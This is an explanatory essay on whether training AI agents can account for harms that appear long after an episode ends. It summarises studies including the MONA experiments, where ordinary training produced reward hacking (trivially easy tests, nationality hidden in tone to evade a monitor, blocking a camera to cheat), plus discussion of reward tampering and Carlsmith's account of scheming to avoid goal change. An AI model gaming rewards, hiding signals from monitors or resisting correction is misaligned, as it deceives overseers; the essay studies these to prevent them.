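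Hidden flaws eventually enter the record, but some harms never do, because nobody thinks to write them down or because the people who keep the record blame something else. Someone writing forecasting questions in 1935 would not have asked about the ozone layer. The Post Office's files listed false shortfalls as theft, so an agent trained on them would have learned to accuse subpostmasters.

### A year in an afternoon

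A simulation can bring later consequences into a short episode by speeding up whatever causes them. The consequences of technical debt come mostly from new requirements, so a developer can ask for the changes one after another.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems, each of which grows over three to eight rounds. The agent starts each new round from its own earlier code, without the earlier conversation, and never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. The second round extends it to two more programming languages, later rounds add new kinds of search, and the fifth adds another three languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific code throughout the first version has to rewrite it twice.

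None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of the 196 rounds. That share rises to 28.1% without the tests carried over from earlier rounds, and to 66.8% if only the basic functions count. Across all models, the basic functions worked in 64.6% of rounds at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of a program's complexity had piled up in a few tangled functions, which they call erosion. They count the independent paths through each function (its cyclomatic complexity) and define the function's mass as

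mass = paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 human projects. It rose over time in 77% of the agents' attempts and 53% of the human projects. The agents' code also deteriorated about five times as fast per step, but this comparison is unfair to the agents because each of their steps was a whole new specification, while a step in the human projects was one saved change.

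Instructions helped only in part. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model passed only 9.2% of the rounds instead of 14.8%. The prompts generally helped the agents start cleaner but didn't stop the decline in later rounds. Training might do better, since a developer could make the reward depend on the last round as well as the first. An early design that made the fifth round easy would then get a higher reward than one that made it hard.

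The simulation also has to run long enough. None of these problems has more than eight rounds. If each round stood for a month's changes, the billing shortcut would still have saved a net 24 hours after eight rounds, so training would reinforce it. The shortcut becomes a net loss only after 20 rounds. GPT-5.5 took six minutes per round on average, so 30 rounds would take about three hours, which is short enough for an ordinary training episode.

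Business simulations also model the passage of time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, the agent acted as though its orders had arrived when they had not. It could not restock the machine, emailed a support team that did not exist, announced after about 18 simulated days that it was closing the business, and then protested when the fees continued. A later version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a whole simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), another vending machine benchmark. *AutoVend* lists several similar simulations of online shops and a supermarket, and explains that they were built because a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the sale.

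No one seems to have programmed that breakdown into Vending-Bench. It followed from the simulation's delivery times and fees. A simulation can therefore produce harms that its makers did not foresee, but only from causes they included. Orlanski and colleagues wrote all 36 problems themselves, and the changes in them are new features. If the archive importer went through eight such rounds, it might gain a progress bar and support for more formats, but nobody would send it a malicious archive, and the missing check would not lower the agent's score. The makers could add an attacker who devises his own attacks. If he only repeated a known attack, an ordinary test on the first day would work as well.

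The makers of a simulation also decide how often things go wrong in it. The loan in the mortgage example is worth making if house prices fall one year in twenty, but not if they fall one year in ten. A developer who built in the lower rate could simulate 10,000 years in moments and estimate the average yearly profit to within about $12, and the agent would learn to make the loan. Simulating more years makes the estimate more precise but can't correct the one-in-twenty figure, which came from the same short history that misled the lenders.

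### Correcting the reward later

A developer who doesn't trust a prediction or a simulation can keep the agent's attempts and grade them when the real results arrive. Han and colleagues built such a system for forecasts. Every day at 20:00, it gives an agent about 500 questions on events due the next day, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature. The agent searches the web and answers each question four times. The software stores the attempts without a reward until 20:30 the next day, when it looks up the results, fills in the rewards and updates the model.

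After eight days, all three small models trained by Han and colleagues were more accurate and better calibrated, and in some cases they beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search. Part of the gain may come from the models learning to look up betting odds, since the system didn't block prediction markets. The experiment still shows that training can work when the reward comes a day after the attempt.

On average, 35.65% of the questions had no result at the appointed time, because a website was slow to publish it or the event was postponed or cancelled. The system discarded those questions. Han and colleagues call this wasteful and leave longer delays to future work. Discarding would be a bigger problem for delayed harms, because it would remove the cases that take longest to appear. With a six-month limit and a mean lifetime of four years, 88% of security flaws would still be hidden when grading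 ended. Sound code never produces a result, so the developer can't tell it from code with a hidden flaw.

The developer can give the agent a best-guess reward at once, instead of waiting, and correct it as information comes in. For example, the four attempts at the import feature earned 1, 1, 1 and 0. If only the first contains the flaw and someone finds it three months later, the developer changes that attempt's reward to 0. The advantages then change as follows.

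| Attempt | Original advantage | Corrected advantage | Extra update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, with the flaw | +1/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| Passed, sound | +1/3 | +2/3 | +1/3 |
| Passed, sound | +1/3 | +2/3 | +1/3 |
| Failed | −1 | −2/3 | +1/3 |

The extra update reverses the mistaken encouragement and strengthens the sound versions. The model will have changed in the meantime, so the update will be somewhat out of date, but three months fits within an ordinary training run.

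Even with better initial guesses, the corrections would still be necessary. If the developer knows only that one change in ten has a flaw, the best provisional penalty for every attempt that passes is a tenth of the damage a flaw would cause. Because the penalty is the same for all of them, it doesn't teach the agent which ones to avoid. The agent can learn that only after somebody finds the flaw, unless a reviewer or a scanner can tell the attempts apart sooner.

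Agents trained on later results should become better at planning ahead, so a company might adopt late corrections even if it didn't care about safety. That planning ability is also the main objection to late corrections. Suppose two agents write importers with the same flaw, and attackers break into both. The first importer kept a log, so investigators trace the break-in to the agent's code, and the developer lowers that agent's reward. The second kept no log, so nobody finds the cause, and the other agent's reward stands. Over many such cases, the corrections would favour code whose failures are hard to trace. An agent that could plan far enough ahead might also try to influence the people who make the corrections, or to change the stored rewards itself.

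David Lindner described on AXRP a method that rewards an agent's plans based on a person's foresight. It is designed to prevent reward tampering by never counting future rewards toward the current action, which late grading has to do. The agent therefore gains nothing now by tampering with a reward it will receive later.

How serious the objection is depends on what the model learns to value. If it learns to pursue a high final reward, it has a reason to interfere with the corrections. If it learns simply to avoid harming people, later changes to its reward give it no such reason. The two models could behave identically until one has a chance to interfere.

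### Lessons that reach a different model

Carlsmith's limit falls at the end of the training run, so a developer could avoid it by never ending the run. The developer would deploy the model and keep updating it on results from real customers and attackers. The proposal "The Era of Experience" goes in this direction. As quoted in the critical essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, it suggests that agents connected to the world could take their rewards from sources such as profit, error rates, exam results, and health and climate measurements.

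Some of those signals arrive within days, but others take as long as the harms themselves, and a fast signal such as profit is again a surrogate. Continual updating also corrects a mistake only after the agent has made it. That is good enough for a badly designed billing program, but it would not have been for CFCs, because gas that had already escaped would stay in the air however well the agent behaved afterwards. An agent also can't learn from results it never sees. If early bad luck teaches it to refuse a sound kind of loan, it stops making those loans and gets no evidence that it was wrong.

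Few models stay in the lead long enough to learn much this way. In 2026, Epoch AI put the median lead among top models at seven weeks. The mean lifetime of a security flaw is four years, about 30 times as long. By the end of a seven-week lead, people would have found about 3% of the flaws that a model wrote on its first day. A company may keep a model in service after a rival overtakes it, but has little reason to keep training it for years.

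A developer can still use harms discovered years later to train its newer models. If investigators trace a break-in to code that a model wrote in 2026, the developer can use the case to train its 2030 model. It can't simply reuse the correction for the original code, because the new model would almost never write that code word for word. Instead, it would create a new task in which the model works on the project as it stood in 2026, with the attack as a hidden test. This method has the same gaps as other training on past records, but these records describe mistakes that AI agents actually make.

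The first usable examples would appear well before 2030. If agents had written 100,000 flaws on a given day, people would have found more than 3,000 of them within seven weeks, enough to build a large set of training tasks. But most of those would be the flaws that are easy to find, and a successor trained on them might learn to avoid obvious flaws while still writing ones that stay hidden for years. When a single event, such as a fall in house prices, causes most of the damage, there may be no early cases at all.

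Someone also has to know which model wrote the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* could trace problems to AI tools only because the tools had signed their commits. If a programmer pastes in an agent's flawed code under their own name, an investigator who finds the flaw four years later will trace it to the programmer, and the company that trained the agent may never hear of it.

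## Whether caution learned on short tasks extends to long delays

An agent might avoid a delayed harm even if training never penalized it for causing that harm. Language models' training text contains many warnings about malicious file names in archives. A coding agent that has read them, and has learned in general to consider the consequences of its actions, could add the missing file-name check to the import feature.

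Reading the warnings is evidently not enough. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested had presumably read about the same kinds of flaw, yet the best of them wrote secure, working code on only a quarter of the tasks. An agent also has to foresee a harm that is years away and act differently now because of it. It could learn to foresee harms on short tasks without learning to change its behavior in response.

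### Planning further ahead than training did

Planning learned over 100 days could carry over to 10,000 days (about 27 years) in several ways. An agent that can predict one month ahead could look further ahead by repeating the prediction month by month. It could reason from general facts that hold over any period, such as the fact that attackers look for unchecked input. It may have learned a general way of grouping small steps into bigger ones, which would work for weeks and years as well as for minutes and hours. Or it could gather money and influence now, because they will be useful whatever it has to do later. Training on gradually longer tasks would also weed out ways of thinking that work only over short periods.

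Repeated prediction is the weakest of these. Suppose an agent is right about the next month 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it is right about every one of n months is

0.95ⁿ

which is 74% for six months and less than 9% for four years. General reasoning avoids this problem, since nobody has to predict each month of a program's life to know that an unchecked file name is dangerous. But it needs the relevant fact, which nobody had about CFCs in 1935. Gradually longer tasks also weed out only the methods that fail within the longest task.

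Even if planning does extend to long delays, concern for side effects may not. Suppose two coding agents have learned not to break existing features because tests guard those features in training. One has learned the goal of keeping the project working, and the other has learned the goal of passing the tests. If both get better at planning, the first may start to consider an attack that could come three years later, while the second only gets better at passing tests. Their scores on short tasks would look the same. Planning further ahead helps an agent pursue any goal, which is a reason to expect planning ability to spread to new situations. Concern for others spreads with it only if the agent has learned that concern as a goal.

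### A simulated business over 90 days

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), of the company Oro AI, tested whether agents respond to costs that appear weeks later. They built a simulated produce wholesaler, where an agent buys the stock for 90 days. The agent starts a new conversation each morning, with only the business records and its own notebook as a record of earlier days. In some versions, restaurants that receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, the business loses two-thirds of their orders. The agent can prevent this by turning on a protection setting, which fills any gap with emergency purchases at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

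The score is the profit at the end of the quarter, minus an allowance for orders that lost customers would have placed over the next 28 days. This includes the delayed cost, so an agent that cared only about its score had a reason to act.

Agents rarely protected their customers in time. Of the 323 quarters with customers who could react, agents linked the falling orders to their own short deliveries in 69 (21.4%). They also protected all the customers within three mornings of writing this down in only 12 (3.7%). Grok 4.7 made the link in 26 quarters but never protected all the customers within three mornings. On day 33 of one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed the fall on outside demand, and it didn't turn on the protection until day 71.

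The 3.7% figure slightly understates the agents' performance, because an agent that protected everybody from the start had nothing to change later. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was already protecting 93.5% of customers' product lines by day 14. But in 107 of the 136 cases where an agent had written down how much of a product it expected to sell, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Only three of the 16 models made more money on average than a fixed buying rule.

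Bansal and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the last part of a quarter and tested it on whole quarters. They took recorded quarters from other models, restored the business to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had the small model finish the quarter four times from that point. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final profit beat the recorded one and 0 otherwise. Training episodes covered 5 to 30 mornings, while each test covered 90 at a business the model had not seen.

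| Over 12 test quarters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Times the agent switched protection off, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters losing over $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Average result | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The difference in profit could be due to chance, since its standard error is $1,133. The steadier protection is more convincing, though both versions had instructions to protect every customer from the first day. The habit of sticking to a cautious instruction carried over from practice of at most one month to a period of three months, but the model didn't have to work out for itself that customers would leave.

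The rest of its planning did not keep up either. The trained model held about 0.9 days of stock, but its suppliers took 1.3 days to deliver, so it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. It had never practised the first 60 days of a quarter, when a buyer sets up its stock and suppliers. That may be one reason, but the researchers also suspect a rule in the instructions that discouraged larger stocks.

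### Costs that the score leaves out

The wholesaler is too easy a test of harms that appear after an episode ends, because its score included the delayed cost. Experiments that leave a delayed harm out of the score are hard to find, and those that come close have other weaknesses.

Several studies use a shared resource, such as a simulated fishery where agents decide each month how much to catch. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish population alive for the full 12 months. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and all the Llama and Qwen models failed, typically by catching over 70% of the fish at the start and emptying the fishery within two months. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language models also used up a shared supply of apples that groups of people usually preserved. These agents reduced their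 own later harvests, so they lacked foresight even about outcomes that counted toward their own results.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) extended the fishery to 120 rounds and found a different result with agents that had better foresight. Using a new method of coordination, the agents kept the fishery full until near the end, then emptied it. This maximized their score, because the game had a known last round and gave the remaining fish no value. An observer therefore can't tell from more than 100 rounds of careful fishing whether an agent cares about the fish or only about its catch. The result doesn't show that the agents would empty a real sea, since nothing depended on the imaginary fish after the game.

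The tangled code that Orlanski and colleagues measured is closer to a delayed harm that the score doesn't count. The ordinary instructions told agents to solve the current problem and keep track of the software it needed, and the agents never saw their code's quality scores. Besides the prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, the researchers tried one that asked the agent to write a plan first. The table gives the average erosion (the share of complexity in tangled functions) under each prompt.

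| Model | Ordinary instructions | Plan first | Avoid listed habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The models were able to write tidier code, and did so when asked. Telling them what to avoid helped more than asking them to plan, which suggests that naming a harm works better than asking for general foresight. But Orlanski and colleagues found that neither kind of advice raised the share of rounds in which a model passed every test, and most combinations lowered it. If tidy code ever helps these agents, it does so after the eighth round, when the longest problems end, and an agent judged on those eight rounds lost little by neglecting it.

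Some harms that training neglects are also small. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents whose earlier changes had passed all the tests did about as well working on their own code as on the developers' code, although nobody had rewarded them for making later work easy. The result held when the researchers excluded tasks that the earlier changes had already solved. But the experiment covered only one or two later changes, and code that passes every test is probably better than the agents' usual work.

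### Training an agent to care about later years

A developer who doesn't want to rely on luck could try to train concern for delayed consequences directly. One way Carlsmith considers is to use longer episodes. If episodes last a month, an update can punish an agent for ignoring a consequence three weeks away, so the agent learns to consider such consequences. Later events still fall outside the incentivized episode. Training would work against an agent that gave up some of this month's reward for a benefit in five years, unless the agent was behaving well only to get through training. It would also discourage a coding agent from spending an extra hour to prevent a break-in in 2029 if that hour reduced its reward.

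Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. An agent that has practised thinking a month ahead has better models of long-term effects and is more used to paying attention to them, so it already has some of what pursuing a long-term goal requires. He also suspects that an agent trained to care about the next month or year would be more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes, but he calls this intuition "very hazy" and says he can't justify it.

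In his other case, the episodes stay short and the agent's reward depends on what a judge expects to happen later. A company that wants an agent to maximise next year's profit doesn't have time for many year-long attempts, but a manager can read the agent's plans and score how promising they look. The agent may then learn to write plans that impress the manager. If the method works as intended, though, the agent comes to care about profits that never affected its reward.

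The manager is guessing, so she may see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but miss that it will also harm people outside the company. An agent whose goal is honest success would then earn the same reward as one whose goal is success by any means. Scoring plans by their actual results after three years could distinguish the two agents. Carlsmith concludes that a noisy judge makes it easier to instil a dangerous goal by accident.

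Long-term goals are dangerous because they give an agent reasons to act against its developer. An agent that wants a particular result in 2029, unlike one that cares only about today's task, has a reason to stay in use until then and to stop anyone from changing its goal. Behaving well in training could serve both purposes, a strategy Carlsmith calls scheming. A judge who is accurate and hard to manipulate reduces the risk, because the agent then does as well by pursuing the real goal as by studying the judge. Carlsmith offers arguments but no experiments for this part of his case.

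Caution doesn't always require long-term goals. A programmer can check file names out of habit without thinking about what might go wrong years later, and the same habit gives an agent no new reason to resist being changed. But a habit covers only the harms that someone thought to include in training.

### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

A developer can also keep the agent short-sighted and have someone else consider the long-term effects of its actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," which team member David Lindner explained on the podcast AXRP.

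Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an action according to all the reward that follows it. Leaving out any discount, the total for an action at step i of an episode with T steps is

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA replaces this with

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action actually led to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but each step of a plan earns reward only if it looks sensible to the overseer when the agent takes it.

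Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A checker gives the tests 0.9 for correctness whether they are thorough or trivially easy. The agent's code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones, so it encourages easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step using only the checker's score, which is 0.9 either way, so it favours neither kind of test. If the checker scored thorough tests slightly higher, MONA would favour them, whereas ordinary training would do so only if the difference were more than 0.4.

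Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in their first experiment, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too simple, such as tests that always had the same right answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The agent trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Both agents received the same rewards for each step, and their training differed only in how it credited those rewards to earlier steps.

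In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers invented data in which nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to signal nationality through its tone. It praised the low debts of a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, but for an English applicant with identical finances, it stressed how little money was left over. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this agent's results got much worse, while those of the MONA agent hardly changed. The penalty apparently didn't cause the hidden signalling, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality and it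 still signalled through tone.

The third experiment used a small grid, where the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The second box is worth as much as 100 steps, and an episode has at most 50, so cheating always earns a higher score. Heath (2026) analysed data released by the team in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. A small neural network cheated in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and in none after MONA. It did the task as intended in 7.7% of episodes after ordinary training and in 99.9% after MONA.

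### What the overseer has to see

None of these experiments involved a long delay. The language models took two steps per episode, and the harm was detectable at the end of the episode. The results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive to set up a cheat now and benefit from it later, but they don't show that an overseer can foresee a harm that takes years to appear.

The agent leaves out the file-name check in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't help with bad single steps that earn high reward, so the overseer has to notice the omission. MONA would help more with the importer that kept no log, because under MONA the agent gets no later reward for having left investigators no record.

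This approach requires the developer to give up grading actions by their later results. When approval in the loan experiment depended on what a fixed copy of the model later decided, the agent learned to influence that copy, and nationality began to affect decisions again. If a break-in happens in 2029, the overseer can still learn from it what to look for next time.

Relying on a better-informed forecaster is also risky. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market to judge the rewritten loan applications. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without explaining how the agent would get it. The overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it.

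Farquhar and colleagues admit several other limits. MONA removes a training incentive but can't guarantee good behaviour, since an agent may have picked up bad aims elsewhere. The agent still has a reason to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good. Each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, which could mean very small steps for a very capable agent. The agent will also miss good plans that no human understands. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until the program won. They proposed MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and didn't recommend it for those of 2025.

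Developers would probably want software to do much of the approving, because people are slow and expensive. Heath tried this on the grid with simple statistical models trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that the software's approval prevented cheating, because an agent that can barely push a box has few chances to block a camera. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might bring back the useful behaviour, the cheating or both.

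## Which of these delays training could catch up with

A security flaw and a bad mortgage can each take years to do damage, but for different reasons, and what training can do about the delay depends on the reason. The table compares the five kinds of harm. Weakened institutions have two rows because a loss of skill and a loss of checking cause different delays. The billing and mortgage rows come from worked examples, and the others from real cases.

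| Harm and action | What a score at the time would have shown | Harm delay | Recognition delay | What sets the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaw: miscalculating a message length in server firmware | The server starts | Over 18 years, if an attack comes | None yet, as no attack is known | How soon somebody looks in the right place |
| Technical debt: copying the billing code | 40 hours saved | 20 months until a net loss | Possibly endless, since nobody records the lost hours | Extra work adding up |
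| Loss of skill: using AI in colonoscopies | Detection 2.9 points higher with AI | Perhaps 3 months | Until somebody measures unaided work | Fading practice |
| Loss of checking: trusting Horizon | Complete accounts, or an apparent theft | Almost none | 10 years to the first press report, 20 to the judgment | People dismissing complaints |
| Ecological damage: buying CFC-12 | A cheap, safe refrigerant | About 50 years | About 6 years | A gas that rises and breaks down slowly |
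| Financial loss: approving a risky mortgage | A profit in nine years out of ten | 10 years on average | Short for the loss, years for its cause | A rare fall in house prices |

Horizon's harm began almost at once, and the doctors' loss of skill, if it was real, appeared within three months. Both delays would fit inside an ordinary training run. A developer would still have missed the harms, because the doctors' decline didn't show up in the same-day comparison and the Post Office blamed Horizon's errors on subpostmasters. So the length of a delay is a poor guide to whether training can correct the harm.

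### Flaws that nobody has found

A security flaw is in the code from the first day, and most of the delay is the time until somebody notices it. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), from the code-hosting company GitHub, put the typical wait at 218 weeks before disclosure, 4.4 weeks to release a fix and 10 weeks to alert users. About 94% of that time comes before disclosure, though GitHub warns that its method probably overstates the 218 weeks.

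A longer episode only gives other people more time to find the flaws. In an 8.6-month run, they would find and fix about 16% of the flaws an agent wrote on the first day. Searching harder could find flaws before the episode ends. Forescout's scan rediscovered 40% of known flaws, and a tool that Qu trained on the history of the Linux kernel may do much better (*Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, 2026). On changes from 2024, which the tool had not seen, it caught 92.2% of those that introduced a known bug and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the rest. If one change in ten introduces a bug, about nine in ten of the tool's warnings would be right.

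The tool would probably do worse on the flaws that matter most. Only 158 of the 125,183 bugs in Qu's data had an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the tool learned from bugs that people had already found. Qu also notes that the tool can't catch mistakes in logic that don't show in the form of the code. A simulated attacker might catch some of those if it could devise new attacks. Training that searched for flaws could probably catch most of the familiar kinds, but unfamiliar kinds could still stay hidden for years.

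### Damage that builds up

The damage from technical debt, lost practice and CFCs builds up gradually and becomes serious only later. An episode would have to last 20 months to show the total damage from the billing shortcut, and about half a century for the refrigerant. But a developer can often measure the buildup, for example through duplicated code, a doctor's unaided detection rate or tonnes of gas, and penalize the agent for each addition.

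Training could catch up with most of the delay before technical debt causes harm, because an agent can go through 30 rounds of simulated changes in a few hours. The changes have to resemble what customers will ask for, but a developer can draw them from the histories of old projects.

A simulation of doctors would have to predict how people change their habits, which nobody knows how to do reliably. But if hospitals kept holding regular days without AI, a loss of skill would show up within the training run. Training could then catch up with this delay too, though doctors would lose the tool's help on those days.

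A developer could have penalized the agent for every tonne of CFCs on the day it bought them, but only after the 1974 warning. Training can therefore account for slow physical damage only after somebody has understood the mechanism.

### Losses that wait for a rare event

The risky loan earns $300 in a normal year and loses $5,000 when house prices fall. If p is the chance of a fall in any year, the lender breaks even when

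300 × (1 − p) = 5,000 × p

which gives a p of about 5.7%, or one year in 18. The developer doesn't need to know the exact chance, only whether prices fall more or less often than that. Unfortunately, a few decades of records can't reliably distinguish one year in ten from one in twenty, and the break-even point lies between them.

Training can do less to shorten this delay than any other in the table. Longer episodes help very slowly, and more loans from the same market hardly help at all. A simulation can show how much the lender would lose if prices fell, even when nobody knows how likely a fall is. A lender that can survive a loss of $1 million could train its agent to hold no more than 200 such loans. That limit would keep the lender in business through one fall, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should make any of the loans.

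### Harm that people were slow to recognise

The Post Office could have tested Horizon on its first day by setting up a dummy branch, entering transactions whose true total it knew, and comparing that total with Horizon's. This would not have required a long episode or a forecast. The test would have caught only the bugs those transactions triggered, but repeating it with many patterns of trade would have caught more.

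Training could catch up with this delay almost immediately if the grader has no stake in defending the software. That condition may be harder to meet than any technical one, because the company that buys a system often controls the records of how well it works.

### Can longer tasks close the gap?

The argument that task horizons can't catch up with delayed harm has three premises:

1. An outcome has to occur before anyone can score it.
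2. Some outcomes take longer to occur than any training run lasts.
3. Giving agents longer tasks doesn't make those outcomes occur sooner.

If all three are true, then training that scores outcomes will always miss some harms, however long agents' tasks become.

The first premise is true by definition, but it only rules out rewards based on the final damage. A developer can still base rewards on the cause of that damage. A reviewer can penalise a missing file-name check before any attack, and a developer who knows the chemistry can penalise the release of a tonne of CFC-12 before it reaches the stratosphere.

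The second premise depends on how fast AI improves. Chips and methods together now improve about fourfold a year, which makes the best length for a training run about 8.6 months. By the same formula, a four-year run would make sense only if improvement slowed to about 28% a year, and even that would be far too short for damage to the ozone layer to appear. The premise holds for any single model, although a developer can still use one model's mistakes to train a later one.

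The third premise is true of gases and house prices, which don't move faster when an agent can do a year's work. It is false where the delay comes from work that nobody has done yet. An agent that can do a month of security research can examine code that no human had time to read, so longer task horizons do shorten the time it takes to find many security flaws. The argument therefore holds for ozone loss and bad mortgages but largely fails for hidden flaws. It is irrelevant to technical debt, because a developer can simulate the requests for changes and make them arrive faster.

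### How much harm is still hidden

Agents that write code faster also add flaws faster, and a theorem about queues called Little's law gives the number still hidden. If items arrive at an average rate λ and each stays for an average time W, the average number present is

L = λ × W

John Little, who published the first general proof of Little's law in 1961, explains it with a supermarket. If 60 customers arrive each hour and each stays for half an hour, there are 30 in the shop on average. The total time customers spend there in a day, A, divided by the length of the day, T, is the average number present. A divided by the number of customers, N, is the average stay. Since A/T = (N/T) × (A/N), the average number present equals the arrival rate times the average stay.

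If agents write 100 flaws a year and each lasts four years, the software contains 400 flaws at any time. If they write 1,000 a year, it will eventually contain 4,000.

As Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, points out, the law holds exactly for any finite period, even if arrivals speed up or slow down. But it describes what has already happened, which puts its users "in the measurement business, not the forecasting business". The figure of 4,000 is a forecast, and it assumes that flaws still last four years. If they also have the same chance of a fix each month, the number t years after the tenfold rise is

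4,000 − 3,600 × exp(−t/4)

| Years after the rise | Flaws still in the code | Flaws fixed in the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,196 | 204 |
| 2 | 1,816 | 380 |
| 4 | 2,676 | 624 |
| 10 | 3,704 | 916 |

After one year, the number of fixed flaws has doubled, but agents are writing ten times as many flaws as before. A developer who used the count of fixed flaws to decide how heavily to penalise flaws would set the penalty much too low.

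Liu and colleagues have already measured a stock of this kind for technical debt. They found that the number of problems from AI-signed commits that were still in the code had passed 100,000 by February 2026 and was still rising. Most are minor, and the total is rising partly because people are using AI tools more.

A tenfold rise may be too high. The Cursor adopters that He and colleagues studied added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain soon faded. Code that never reaches users also does them no harm. Better models may make fewer mistakes per line, and with ten times as much code, halving the rate of flaws would reduce the eventual stock from 4,000 to 2,000. The evidence for that improvement is mixed. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports Wessling's finding that 45% of AI-written code samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did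 no better. Most hidden flaws never lead to an attack, so a stock of 4,000 flaws doesn't mean 4,000 break-ins.

### Longer tasks may create longer delays

As agents become more capable, companies may also trust them with work that stays in use longer. Suppose a company first has an agent build a sales report, which would take a person 40 hours and whose mistakes become apparent after six months. Later it has an agent build a pension system, which would take a person 4,000 hours and whose mistakes become apparent after five years, when more of the members retire. Working around the clock at five times a person's speed, the agents need 8 hours for the report and 33 days for the pension system.

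The pension system task is 100 times as long as the sales report task, but its harm takes only 10 times as long to appear. The delay therefore falls from about 550 times the episode's length to 55 times. However, the sales report's six-month delay fits inside an 8.6-month training run and the pension system's five-year delay doesn't, so training could have responded to some mistakes in the report but to almost none in the pension system.

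This is a conjecture about what companies will do, with some support from Alexopoulos and colleagues, who found that the average lifetime of a flaw closely followed the average age of a project's code. Both averages rose over the years in Chromium, the Linux kernel and the Apache web server, and fell slightly in Firefox. That fits the idea that flaws go unnoticed for longer in longer-lasting software, but it doesn't show that longer tasks cause longer delays. A small change can also last a long time, as the faulty calculation in EDK II did for more than 18 years. And a company would presumably test a pension system more thoroughly than a sales report, which could shorten the delay.

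### If AI finds flaws faster than it adds them

The stock shrinks if AI speeds up the search more than it speeds up the writing. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models hidden flaws as a pool that new code keeps refilling. Write U for the number of hidden flaws, η for the new ones each year, λ for the rate at which people find each flaw, and k for the factor by which AI speeds up the search. Leaving out flaws that disappear when somebody rewrites the code, U changes each year by

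η − kλU

and it settles where the two terms are equal, at U = η / (kλ). With 100 new flaws a year and a four-year wait, λ is 1/4 and U is 400. If search becomes ten times faster, U falls to 40. If writing also becomes ten times faster, U returns to 400.

To keep up with a tenfold rise in flaws, AI search would therefore have to cut the average wait from four years to 4.8 months. People would then find about 83% of an agent's first-day flaws within an 8.6-month training run. On this view, the same progress that produces more flaws could also let people find most of them during training.

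Recent disclosures support this view. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large American firms for defensive work. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures and still fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

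The benefits may also have spread, because AI in a few firms freed skilled people to search software that the model had not reached. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

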